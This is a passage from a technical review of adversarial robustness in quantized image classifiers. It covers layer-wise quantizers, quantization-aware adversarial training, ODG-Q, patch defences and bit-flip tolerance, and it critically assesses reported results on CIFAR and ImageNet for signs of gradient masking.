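Song and colleagues attribute the effect to added nonlinearity, but a layer with remapped weights is still linear in its input. A more likely cause is that the mapping enlarges the logits. It multiplies the smallest weights by up to 46, and larger weights in the final layer can saturate the softmax, as happened in Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks. Saturation would also explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded, since it works on the logits directly. Rescaling the logits before running PGD would test this explanation.

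### Choosing a quantizer for each layer

The 2020 experiments also combined adversarial training with QAT. Song and colleagues report that this did worse than adversarial training alone, but they give no figures. In the follow-up, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, kept the adversarially trained weights and changed the quantizer. Their algorithm treats each layer separately:

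1. Round the layer's weights to 1 bit using evenly spaced levels.
2. Compute the spectral norms of the rounded weights and of the weight error. If the rounded weights' norm is more than 110% of the original norm, or the error's norm is above a threshold, add a bit and try again. The error threshold is 0.3 if the layer's original norm is below 3, and 1.5 otherwise.
3. Do the same with logarithmic levels, which lie closer together near zero.
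4. Keep whichever of the two results has the smaller error norm.

The search requires no retraining or attacks. Song, Ranjan and Li chose the thresholds by experiment and say that they do not try to justify them. The thresholds are odd because they allow an error of about 10% of the norm in a layer with a norm of 2.9, but 48% in a layer with a norm of 3.1. The last step also doesn't take bit width into account, so it can choose a 5-bit candidate over a 3-bit one.

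On CIFAR-10, the algorithm chose logarithmic levels for all 32 layers. It gave 4 bits to the first two layers and the last one, 2 bits to nine layers in between, and 3 bits to the other 20. On MNIST, it chose 3-bit logarithmic rounding for every layer, except that the first layer got evenly spaced levels and the third got 4 bits.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the adversarially trained networks. The gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, and the other attacks are white-box.

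| Data set | Weights | Clean | Strong FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Gray-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full precision | 98.4 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| MNIST | 3-bit, even | 42.7 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| MNIST | 3-bit, logarithmic | 93.5 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 92.1 | 86.0 |
| MNIST | Layer-wise | 94.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 93.0 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 87.3 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |
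| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit, even | 19.8 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit, logarithmic | 33.9 | 21.1 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Layer-wise | 81.8 | 34.7 | 48.6 | 60.1 | 75.7 |

Song, Ranjan and Li claim that the method restores robustness to the full-precision level. That is roughly right for white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, but on that dataset clean accuracy is 5.5 points lower than at full precision and gray-box PGD accuracy is 4.9 points lower. On MNIST, white-box PGD accuracy is 12 points lower.

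Only the weights are rounded, so the gradient with respect to the image doesn't pass through a quantizer and is exact. The small gains under white-box PGD and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 therefore can't come from a poor gradient approximation, but rounding may have changed the scale of the logits, which would weaken PGD. The two PGD columns are not comparable because the gray-box iterative attacks were stronger than the white-box ones.

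The comparison with plain 3-bit logarithmic rounding on CIFAR-10 is more informative than the headline claim. The layer-wise network uses one more bit in the first two layers and the last one, and one bit fewer in nine others, yet its clean accuracy is 81.8% instead of 33.9%. The extra bits presumably account for nearly all of this gain. If so, the early layers matter too, and the 2020 emphasis on the last few was too narrow.

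The error norms predict accuracy poorly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 48 points while the average error norm of the layers whose settings changed stayed at 0.26. The standard deviation across those layers fell from 0.39 to 0.13, so a few badly rounded layers probably caused the earlier accuracy loss. On MNIST, the average error norm halved, from 1.83 to 0.91, but clean accuracy rose by less than one point.

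### Why adversarially trained weights might tolerate rounding worse

One possible reason is that adversarial training spreads the weights out. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) found fewer zero weights in an adversarially trained VGG-16 than in an ordinary one. If the largest weights also grow, an evenly spaced grid needs larger steps. The MNIST results fit this explanation. Switching from even to logarithmic levels at the same 3 bits raised clean accuracy from 42.7% to 93.5%, so the even grid evidently suited those weights badly. On CIFAR-10 the same switch recovered only 14 points, so the spread of the weights can't be the whole explanation there.

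Smaller margins are another possible explanation. Rounding changes a prediction when it shifts the class scores by more than the winning class's lead. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), one 4-bit network's predictions differed from the original network's on 16.7% of held-out images. Adversarially trained networks make less confident predictions, so their leads are probably smaller. Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from the images in pixel space, but a lead that barely changes when the pixels do can still be small enough for weight rounding to erase. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the feedback-trained networks, where widening the margins cut the CIFAR-10 loss from 47 points to 4. But that comparison is with ordinary training, and Song and colleagues did not measure the leads of their adversarially trained networks.

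The third suggestion is that the network lacks spare capacity. The evidence comes from pruning, which removes weights rather than rounding them. *HYDRA* (2020) trained small VGG networks from scratch at different levels of sparsity. With 75% of the weights missing, robust accuracy fell to 0.74 of the dense network's, and it fell faster than clean accuracy did under ordinary training. However, Ye and colleagues found that much of the difficulty lies in training. Their smallest MNIST network reached only 11.35% accuracy when they trained it adversarially from scratch. When they instead pruned a network four times as wide down to that size during adversarial training, it reached 96.2% on clean images and 89.4% under attack, so the small network had enough capacity to be robust. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, also reports that compression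 can preserve robustness if the method takes robustness into account. In the layer-wise experiment, an average of less than 3 bits per layer was enough for 81.8% clean accuracy, so capacity can't explain the drop to 19.8% with 3 bits in every layer.

Tolerance to weight errors also depends on how adversarial training is done. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) added random noise to the weights of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with a norm of up to half that of each layer's weights. This limit is about twice the typical error from 3-bit rounding. The noise raised the loss under PGD attack by 1.21 after plain adversarial training, but by only 0.41 when training also clipped the weights to a limited range. Stopping training early also reduced the increase.

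The increase was 0.35 for networks trained with the method of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which perturbs both the weights and the images to maximize the loss. Random noise differs from rounding, and Stutz and colleagues did not quantize these networks. Still, the more than threefold difference between training methods suggests that adversarial training does not have to produce fragile weights. However, in the 2020 paper, the early-stopped network tolerated weight changes best but was not the most robust, because it hadn't trained for long enough.

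### Eight bits, and fine-tuning after compression

The problem mostly disappears at 8 bits. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) applied 8-bit PTQ to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 85.6%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 rose from 57.2% to 58.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

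*AERIAL* (2026) reports a similar result for EEGNet, a network that classifies brain signals. Its robust accuracy was 22.8% in full precision and between 22.5% and 22.6% after 8-bit PTQ or QAT. Adversarial examples made at one precision worked almost as well at the other, which is evidence against gradient masking. However, EEGNet is a weak test of whether quantization reduces robustness, because it had so little to lose.

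Fine-tuning after 8-bit quantization can affect robustness much more than the quantization itself. When Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned the quantized ResNet-18 on clean images, its clean accuracy rose to 90.8%, but its robust accuracy fell to 4.0%. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples instead kept robust accuracy at 57.2%. Retraining a robust network to recover accuracy lost in quantization therefore needs to include adversarial examples.

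Thorsteinsson and colleagues also propose skipping full adversarial training. They quantize an ordinary network and fine-tune it adversarially for three epochs (passes through the training data). This raised the 8-bit ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 0.1% to 60.0%, higher than that of the fully adversarially trained network. They estimate that adversarial fine-tuning of a compressed CIFAR-10 network takes about 10 minutes, compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training.

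The comparison probably makes fine-tuning look better than it is. Full adversarial training lasted only 20 epochs, whereas Stutz and colleagues trained for 150. It also didn't use momentum, a standard aid to optimization, while the fine-tuning of quantized networks did. The AutoAttack results on larger networks also suggest that the baseline was weak. A fully adversarially trained wide ResNet scored only 20.0% on CIFAR-10, and its quantized and fine-tuned counterpart scored 20.8%. Matching a poorly trained baseline doesn't show that three epochs of fine-tuning can replace a proper adversarial training run.

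The same study includes 4-bit networks, but its robust accuracies on harder data are too low to show the effect of bit width. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned wide ResNet scored 2.6% under attack at 16 bits, 2.8% at 8 bits and 2.4% at 4 bits. Clean accuracy was about 34% at 16 and 8 bits and 25% at 4 bits.

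## Training with quantization and adversarial examples together

Quantization-aware adversarial training attacks and updates the low-precision network that will run on the device, so the network can adapt to its rounding errors during training. An adversarially trained network that is quantized with PTQ can't adapt this way.

### The joint objective and one training step

The objective is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training with rounding added to the loss:

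min over θ, c of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(Q(θ), c; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the full-precision weights, Q(θ) for their rounded values, and c for the clipping ranges of the activation quantizers. *ODG-Q* starts from the same problem, with weights and activations of about 4 bits or fewer. Certified training, covered in a later section, replaces the inner maximization with a provable upper bound on the loss.

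A training step on one batch of images goes as follows.

1. **Quantize.** The software computes Q(θ) from the stored full-precision weights and rounds the activations at every layer.
2. **Attack.** PGD attacks the quantized network, using the STE to get the gradient for each pixel. It usually takes 5 to 10 steps.
3. **Update the weights.** The adversarial images go through the quantized network once more. The STE treats the gradient for Q(θ) as the gradient for θ, and the optimizer changes θ.
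4. **Update the ranges.** The optimizer or a running average adjusts c.

Training needs the full-precision copy because single updates are much smaller than a quantization step. On a 4-bit grid from −0.1 to 0.1, the levels are 0.0133 apart, so if an update of 0.0001 were applied to a rounded weight, the next rounding would erase it. In the full-precision copy, updates accumulate, and about 67 of them in the same direction move a weight from one level to the rounding boundary halfway to the next.

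One way to adjust the ranges is to treat each as a trainable parameter. For an activation a, a range from 0 to c and a bit width b, the step is s = c/(2^b − 1), and the STE gives

∂Q(a)/∂c = 1 if a > c

∂Q(a)/∂c = (round(a/s) − a/s) / (2^b − 1) if 0 ≤ a ≤ c

With 4 bits and a clipping threshold of c = 6, the derivative of the quantized activation with respect to c is 1 for an activation of 7 and −0.017 for an activation of 1.3. A few clipped activations can therefore contribute more to the loss gradient for c than many unclipped ones.

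The other way is to track the activations' typical extremes with a running average, as *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) does. If the software updates this average on every forward pass, it will also update it during the attack, so the network will change while PGD is attacking it. Freezing the average until the attack ends avoids this.

The quantizer ranges can come from clean or attacked activations. Clean ranges clip whatever an attack pushes beyond the usual maximum, which limits the error. But the STE gives clipped activations a gradient of zero, so tight ranges can also keep the attack from finding useful directions. Attacked activations probably spread further, and a wider range makes the quantization steps larger. Guesmi and colleagues set the initial ranges of their low-bit quantizers with short calibration runs on held-out images, then train on batches in which half the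 images are attacked. Which choice gives more robustness is an open question.

### Which network to attack, and which weights to start from

A variant that needs less compute attacks the full-precision copy and trains the quantized network on the resulting examples. The attack's gradients are then exact, and its passes need no simulated rounding. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, attack an unrounded copy of the weights. However, Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples often fail to transfer between bit widths. Training on an example that fools only the full-precision copy does little to correct the quantized network's own weaknesses.

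Training can start from random weights, ordinarily trained weights or weights that are already robust. Random weights need the longest training, and Guesmi and colleagues report that starting directly at very low bit widths is unstable, so they begin at higher precision and add the 5-, 4- and 2-bit quantizers later. Ordinarily trained weights are widely available, and Thorsteinsson and colleagues used them for their three-epoch fine-tuning. Robust weights give the quantized network some robustness from the start but require a full adversarial training run beforehand. The next section gives results from Li and colleagues, who compare the starting points directly.

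*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, compares quantizing during adversarial training with quantizing afterwards. The attack is 20-step PGD, and accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Quantization | Clean | Budget 0.015 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 79.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary | QAT | 74.9 | 58.6 | 52.6 |
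| Ordinary | PTQ | 71.8 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Adversarial | None | 78.3 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Adversarial | QAT | 71.8 | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| Adversarial | PTQ | 65.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

They conclude that QAT preserves robustness better than PTQ. But among the adversarially trained networks, QAT leads PTQ by 6.5 points on clean images and by 5.8 points under attack at the larger budget. QAT evidently produced a better classifier, but these results show no sign that it made the network more resistant to the attack.

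The scores under attack are also hard to believe. At a budget of 0.03, which is nearly 8/255, the adversarially trained full-precision network lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 41. The ordinary QAT network kept 52.6% accuracy without any adversarial training, which suggests that the attack could not use its gradients effectively.

### The cost of the attack

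7-step PGD adds seven forward and backward passes to each batch, so training needs eight instead of one. Low precision doesn't reduce the computation, because training normally simulates the rounding in floating-point arithmetic.

*ODG-Q* reports training times for a 4-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, trained for 300 epochs on one graphics card. Ordinary training took 40.5 minutes. Adversarial training took 365 minutes with 5 PGD steps and 445 with 7, or 9 and 11 times as long. Based on the number of passes, it should have taken only 6 and 8 times as long. Each extra PGD step added about 8 seconds per epoch, roughly the time ordinary training takes per epoch, so the unexplained time must be a fixed overhead in that implementation.

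"Free" adversarial training, called AdvFree in the same experiments, saves computation by using the gradients from each backward pass to update both the weights and the pixels. It repeats this m times on each batch and reduces the number of epochs to match. AdvFree took 64 minutes with m = 4 and 55 minutes with m = 6.

### Quantization as a constraint

Gui and colleagues make compression part of the optimization problem. Their method, Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC), minimizes the adversarial loss subject to two limits:

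‖θ‖₀ ≤ k and |θ|₀ ≤ 2^b

ATMC prunes the network by limiting ‖θ‖₀, the number of nonzero weights in the whole network, and quantizes it by limiting |θ|₀, the number of different nonzero values in a weight matrix. It also writes each layer's weight matrix as UV + C and limits the number of different nonzero values in U, V and C separately. Training determines the permitted values, which need not be evenly spaced. Activations stay in full precision.

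It is difficult to satisfy both limits at once, so ATMC keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, θ, obeys the pruning limit, and the other, θ′, obeys the quantization limit. A correction term u pulls them together. Each round has four parts:

1. PGD attacks the network with weights θ.
2. A gradient step lowers the loss on the attacked images plus (ρ/2)‖θ − θ′ + u‖², where ρ sets the strength of the pull. ATMC then keeps the k largest weights and sets the rest to zero.
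3. A clustering algorithm groups the values of θ + u into 2^b clusters plus one fixed at zero, and θ′ takes the cluster centres.
4. The difference θ − θ′ is added to u.

Suppose a weight is 0.37 and the nearest permitted value is 0.30. The algorithm adds the difference of 0.07 to u, which strengthens the pull towards 0.30 in the next round. If the weight doesn't move, u keeps growing until the weight moves towards 0.30 or θ + u is closer to the next permitted value than to 0.30.

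This procedure doesn't need the STE because it never differentiates through rounding. However, the attack uses θ, while the device would use θ′. The two networks match only to the extent that the copies have converged.

Quantizing weights to 8 bits reduced accuracy only slightly. Gui and colleagues trained and attacked ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 using 7-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8. With 0.5% of the weights kept, robust accuracy was 48.8% with 32-bit weights and 48.1% with 8-bit weights. The drop was 1.6 points with 0.3% kept and 0.8 points with 0.1% kept. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point in each case. Under WRM, an adversarial training method that penalizes large perturbations instead of capping them, 8-bit weights reduced robust accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points.

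On SVHN, joint training with ATMC gave higher robust accuracy than training at 32 bits and then rounding to evenly spaced 8-bit values. The figures were 69.5% and 68.6% with 1% of the weights kept, and 40.3% and 35.3% with 0.1% kept.

The larger gap may have little to do with joint training. Keeping 0.1% of ResNet-34's 21 million weights leaves about 21,000, spread over three matrices in each of 34 layers, or about 200 weights per matrix on average. Since 8 bits allow 256 different values, every weight in many of the matrices could have its own value, and the 8-bit limit would have no effect. The network used for SVHN is half that size, so the same probably applies there. Rounding such a network to a uniform grid still introduces errors, so a fairer test would round the finished network to a non-uniform grid.

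*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* interprets Gui and colleagues' results as a three-way trade-off between robustness, accuracy and compression. Most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from the pruning results. The 8-bit results show only a slight one, and the experiments include no lower bit widths.

### ODG-Q: reused perturbations and aligned features

*ODG-Q* (robust quantization via online domain generalization) aims to make adversarial training take no more computation than ordinary training. Domain generalization means training a model on several kinds of data so that it also works on a kind absent from training. Here the clean images are one kind, the adversarial images made during training are others, and the attacks at test time are the absent kind.

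The method stores between one and six sets of perturbations, each the size of a batch. For every batch, it takes one stored set, clips it to the budget and adds it to the clean images. It then computes the gradient with respect to the pixels once and moves them one step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The network trains on the resulting images, and the method adds the new step to the stored set for later batches. The sets rotate by epoch, and some receive updates more often than others, which is meant to make the perturbations more varied.

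The algorithm stores each perturbation by batch position rather than by image, so the next batch starts from perturbations computed for other images. As printed, it also clips the stored perturbation and the new step separately, so their sum can exceed the budget.

The other component, feature alignment, adds to the training loss the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the last convolutional layer's features for clean and adversarial images. MMD measures how far apart two groups of points are by comparing their average similarity within each group with their average similarity across groups. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. A factor λ, normally 3, weights the MMD term.

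Each batch needs two backward passes, so the method runs for 150 epochs instead of 300. Training takes about 41 minutes. The table shows results, in percent, for the 4-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. PGD uses 20 steps.

| Training | Clean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Black-box FGSM | Black-box PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 31.1 | 9.1 | 43.9 | 22.8 | 41 |
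| 5-step PGD | 72.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 365 |
| 7-step PGD | 65.5 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 51.9 | 43.7 | 445 |
| AdvFree, m = 4 | 83.9 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 41.1 | 28.8 | 64 |
| AdvFree, m = 6 | 81.8 | 42.1 | 20.3 | 47.7 | 27.8 | 55 |
| Defensive Quantization | 84.7 | 45.9 | 24.3 | 41.0 | 29.7 | 46 |
| ODG-Q, one set | 84.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 61.6 | 49.4 | 41 |
| ODG-Q, two sets | 84.9 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 47.5 | 41 |
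| ODG-Q, four sets | 84.9 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 61.6 | 46.7 | 41 |
| ODG-Q, six sets | 84.9 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 61.4 | 47.5 | 41 |

The main result is an average gain of 49.2 points over ordinary training across five white-box tests, but the black-box results undermine it. The network scores about 81% under white-box PGD but only 47% to 49% under black-box PGD. Its robust accuracy can be no higher than the black-box scores, and the gap strongly suggests gradient masking.

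The two PGD-trained baselines show the same symptom, although less severely. The lower of the two PGD scores gives an upper limit on robust accuracy of 49% for ODG-Q, 44% for 5-step PGD training and 24% for Defensive Quantization. ODG-Q may still be the best of the three for the computation it requires, but a stronger attack could change the order. The comparison also puts Defensive Quantization at a disadvantage, because it was apparently tested with the Lipschitz penalty but without adversarial examples, and Lin and colleagues got their best PGD results by combining the two.

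Removing parts of the method shows where the high white-box scores come from. The tests again use 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10, and the full version has four stored sets.

| Version | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.9 | 81.1 | 46.7 |
| No stored perturbations | 77.1 | 77.1 | 46.8 |
| Weaker alignment (λ = 0.3) | 86.5 | 59.2 | 36.5 |
| No alignment | 88.7 | 18.8 | 39.8 |

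Without alignment, white-box PGD does more damage than black-box PGD, as expected. Weak alignment raises white-box accuracy by 40 points but lowers black-box accuracy by 3 points. Full-strength alignment raises white-box accuracy by 62 points over no alignment, but black-box accuracy by only 7. White-box PGD fails against the network without stored perturbations, since it leaves accuracy the same as on clean images, while random Gaussian noise lowers it to 75.1%.

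A plausible explanation is that the network learns to resist only a single gradient step. Training attacks each image with one step from the stored starting point, so the network can keep its features aligned and lower the loss either by becoming stable around the image or by making the gradient near it useless to the attack. Plain FGSM training can mask gradients in the same way.

The results at other bit widths support the view that the training method is to blame. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the white-box PGD attack uses a perturbation budget of 8.

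| Bits | 32 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 88.0 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| Ordinary, PGD | 21.2 | 18.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| ODG-Q, clean | 88.0 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 81.2 |
| ODG-Q, PGD | 82.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 55.3 |

The score is just as high at 32 bits, where there is no low-bit rounding to disturb the gradients. It even exceeds the same network's 82.1% under FGSM, although an iterative attack should be stronger. The attack also looks weak in general, since the ordinary full-precision network still scored 21.2%, compared with 0% to 1% in tests by Gupta and Ajanthan and by Lin and colleagues. The 1-bit network used a λ of only 0.003, so its lower score may reflect weaker alignment as well as lower precision. Without black-box scores at each bit width, the table cannot show how precision affects robustness.

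On MNIST, 4-bit ODG-Q networks scored 99.2% to 99.3% under white-box PGD. The 5-step and 7-step PGD baselines scored 98.9% and 99.1%, while Defensive Quantization scored 65.3% and ordinary training 63.9%. Under black-box PGD, every method scored at least 97.8% except ordinary training, which scored 95.9%. This is an easy test because the budget was again 8, about a tenth of the usual MNIST budget. The results do confirm that ODG-Q saves time, since training took 39 minutes, compared with 372 for 7-step PGD training.

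The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-18 with budgets of 1 and 2. The ODG-Q rows below use six stored sets. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Clean | White-box PGD, 1 | White-box PGD, 2 | Black-box PGD, 1 | Black-box PGD, 2 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, ordinary | 69.9 | 40.5 | 17.5 | 61.8 | 55.3 | 38 |
| 4-bit, ODG-Q | 69.9 | 43.6 | 21.4 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 43 |
| 1-bit, ordinary | 48.9 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 26.7 | 37 |
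| 1-bit, ODG-Q | 47.3 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 28.9 | 40 |

The 4-bit gains of 3 to 5 points are modest but more believable than those on CIFAR-10, because white-box attacks do more damage here than black-box ones. For both 1-bit networks, black-box attacks do more damage, so their gradients weaken white-box attacks even without the new training method. Their robust accuracy at a budget of 2 is at most 27% to 29%.

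PGD used a step size of 4 in these experiments. With a budget of 1 or 2, a step that large always moves a pixel to an edge of its permitted range, so the attack cannot refine a perturbation gradually. Smaller steps would probably lower all the white-box scores.

*ODG-Q* also includes a theorem that bounds the error on attacked test images by the average error on the adversarial training images plus a multiple of the MMD between those and the clean images. The proof assumes that a large enough multiple always exists. If the training perturbations were all zero, the MMD would be zero, and the bound would imply that no attack can raise the error above its value on clean images. That is false, so the theorem doesn't hold as stated.

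### Adversarial patches

A patch attacker can change a small region of the image by any amount but leaves the rest alone, like someone putting a sticker on a road sign. A typical patch on CIFAR-10 is 6 × 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. Results are usually reported as attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

Rounding gives less protection against patches than its effect on transferred pixel attacks would suggest. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on a full-precision ResNet-56 and applied them to versions trained with QAT. Patches made with the LAVAN attack succeeded 86.4% of the time at 32 bits and 73.1% at 2 bits. The success rate of patches made with another attack, GAP, fell from 84.4% to 47.9% over the same range, so transfer depends a good deal on how the attacker makes the patch.

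QADT-R, a 2025 defence against adversarial patches, changes adversarial training in three ways. It optimizes the patches inside the quantized network. At every step, it picks new bit widths for weights and activations from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2. It also adds random noise to the training gradients to make it harder for attackers to optimize a patch, which comes close to deliberate gradient masking.

The 2026 method, TriQDef, trains one set of weights with several quantizers and averages the loss over the bit widths in use. Two penalties discourage similar features and gradients at different bit widths, so that a patch made at one precision should fail at another. The table gives the success rate of LAVAN patches on CIFAR-10, in percent. PBAT is adversarial training with patches at a fixed bit width. Double-Win Quantization trains and runs the network at randomly chosen precisions. New patches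 differ in size, position or bit width from those used in training.

| Defence | 32-bit | 2-bit | 32-bit, new patches | 2-bit, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBAT | 51.4 | 39.7 | 77.2 | 65.3 |
| Double-Win Quantization | 87.9 | 76.4 | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| QADT-R | 28.5 | 19.3 | 30.1 | 21.0 |
| TriQDef | 32.4 | 26.2 | 35.6 | 27.3 |

Both methods improve greatly on PBAT, especially against new patches, but it is unclear how bit width affects them. In the main results for QADT-R, the success rate falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at 2 bits, but in the ablation experiment, the rate for the complete method rises from 24.8% to 31.3%. The ImageNet tables contradict each other in the same way.

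That experiment suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on the gradient noise. At 32 bits, the success rate rose by 9.7 points when Guesmi and colleagues stopped making patches inside the quantized network, by 5.4 points when they fixed the bit width, and by 2.8 points when they removed the noise.

TriQDef mainly addresses patches optimized at a different bit width. An attacker who has the deployed network can optimize a patch at that network's precision, and dissimilar gradients at other precisions offer no obvious protection against this. The best reported evidence on this point comes from PatchAttack, a black-box method that adapts to the target. It succeeded 20.7% of the time against the 2-bit TriQDef network and 49.7% of the time against PBAT.

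### Attacks and memory faults

Low-precision devices can also suffer bit flips, in which radiation or a hardware fault changes a stored weight. *RESQ* (Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a network in three stages to resist both bit flips and adversarial attacks.

The attack-resistance stage uses no adversarial examples. It compares each image x with a coarser version x_q that lacks the k lowest bits of every pixel, and penalizes any difference between the logits g:

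L = cross-entropy + λ‖g(x) − g(x_q)‖²

With k = 4, for example, a pixel value of 201 becomes 192, ignoring the small random noise added before rounding. The network learns to ignore small changes in pixel values. This takes much less computation than PGD, but the changes come from rounding rather than from a search for the most harmful ones.

The next stage freezes the layers with the largest gradients, which in ResNet-18 are mostly early ones. It flips random bits in the remaining weights during training and penalizes the resulting change in output. In the last stage, Mohammadi and colleagues search for a bit width that meets set targets for accuracy and fault tolerance, and quantize the network to it. They store the most significant bit of each weight three times so a majority vote can correct a single flip. Because quantization comes after the robustness training, the method is closer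 to PTQ than to the joint objective.

The quantized ResNet-18 scored 31.0% under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.7% for a quantized network without the treatment. With the treatment, Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, fell from 28.0% to 27.5% on CIFAR-100. These results are hard to interpret because the attack budgets were 0.1 for ResNet-18 and 0.0005 for Swin-Tiny. If pixels run from 0 to 1, those are 25.5 and 0.13 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The first is so large that an untreated network should score close to zero, and the second is smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The clean accuracies also differ between two of the tables. One gives 91.69% for the treated ResNet-18 and 92.82% for the untreated one, and the other swaps these figures.

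The gains against faults are much larger. With 1% of the weight bits flipped, the untreated ResNet-18 fell to 10.0% accuracy, which is chance level, while the treated one kept 74.7%. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that the attack-resistance stage made ResNet-18 more sensitive to bit flips, but that training with bit flips afterwards improved its accuracy under FGSM as well. That comparison used only a one-step attack, so the improvement under attack still needs to be tested with stronger ones.

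## Comparing bit widths on CIFAR and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks keep nearly all their robust accuracy at 8 and 6 bits, and usually at 4 bits. Below 4 bits, published results range from apparent gains to complete failure, and the gains are hard to believe. ImageNet has very little evidence at any bit width, because almost all studies that attacked quantized ImageNet networks used ones without adversarial training.

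### One network, several recipes

Li and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they added adversarial training at different stages, or not at all. They therefore used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 throughout and varied the training recipe. Each network started from random weights, ordinarily trained weights or adversarially trained ("robust") weights. For QAT they used PACT, which learns the clipping range of the activations. Fine-tuning lasted 60 epochs, and training from random weights lasted 200.

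The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Quantization | Starting weights | W4A4 | W6A6 | W8A8 | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTQ | Ordinary | 87.9 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 92.0 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 0.0 |
| PTQ | Robust | 76.2 / 47.8 | 77.0 / 47.7 | 77.0 / 46.6 | 77.1 / 46.4 |
| Ordinary QAT | Random | 91.2 / 0.0 | 91.3 / 0.0 | 91.3 / 0.0 | 91.7 / 0.0 |
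| Ordinary QAT | Ordinary | 91.7 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 0.0 |
| Ordinary QAT | Robust | 89.0 / 0.1 | 90.3 / 0.1 | 90.5 / 0.0 | 90.9 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial QAT | Random | 72.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 46.5 | 74.4 / 46.8 | 76.3 / 46.8 |
| Adversarial QAT | Ordinary | 65.0 / 50.3 | 67.5 / 37.1 | 67.2 / 36.9 | 70.7 / 41.3 |
| Adversarial QAT | Robust | 76.2 / 48.5 | 77.6 / 47.6 | 77.4 / 47.4 | 77.5 / 46.3 |

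The largest effect in the table is the loss of robustness under ordinary QAT, which trains on clean images. Networks that started from robust weights ended with about 0.1% robust accuracy or less. The training on clean images, not the bit width, must have erased the robustness, because the same loss appeared in the full-precision column, where there was no rounding.

After PTQ of robust weights, the paper's table shows a slight rise in robustness, from 46.4% at full precision to 47.8% at W4A4, and a 0.9-point drop in clean accuracy, although the text says that robustness falls as the bit width decreases under this recipe. The result may depend on the quantizer's unevenly spaced levels, since evenly spaced 3-bit levels ruined Song and colleagues' robust network.

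Adversarial QAT worked about equally well whether it started from robust or random weights, although clean accuracy at W4A4 was 4 points lower with random weights. Starting from ordinary weights gave the worst clean accuracy, possibly because 60 epochs were too few to make the network robust.

Adversarial QAT from ordinary weights produced a W4A4 network with 50.3% robust accuracy, 13 points above its 6-bit counterpart, although its clean accuracy was lower. Under attack, it still correctly classified 77% of the images it got right without the attack, compared with 55% to 58% for the other networks in that row. Li and colleagues conclude that lower bit widths help under this recipe, but the 6-bit and 8-bit networks did worse than the full-precision one, so only one network supports this conclusion. Masked gradients could explain the 4-bit network's score, and a transferred attack would be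 a simple way to check.

Of the eight recipes, only ordinary QAT from random weights converged at 2 bits (W2A2), with 87.0% clean accuracy and 0.01% robust accuracy.

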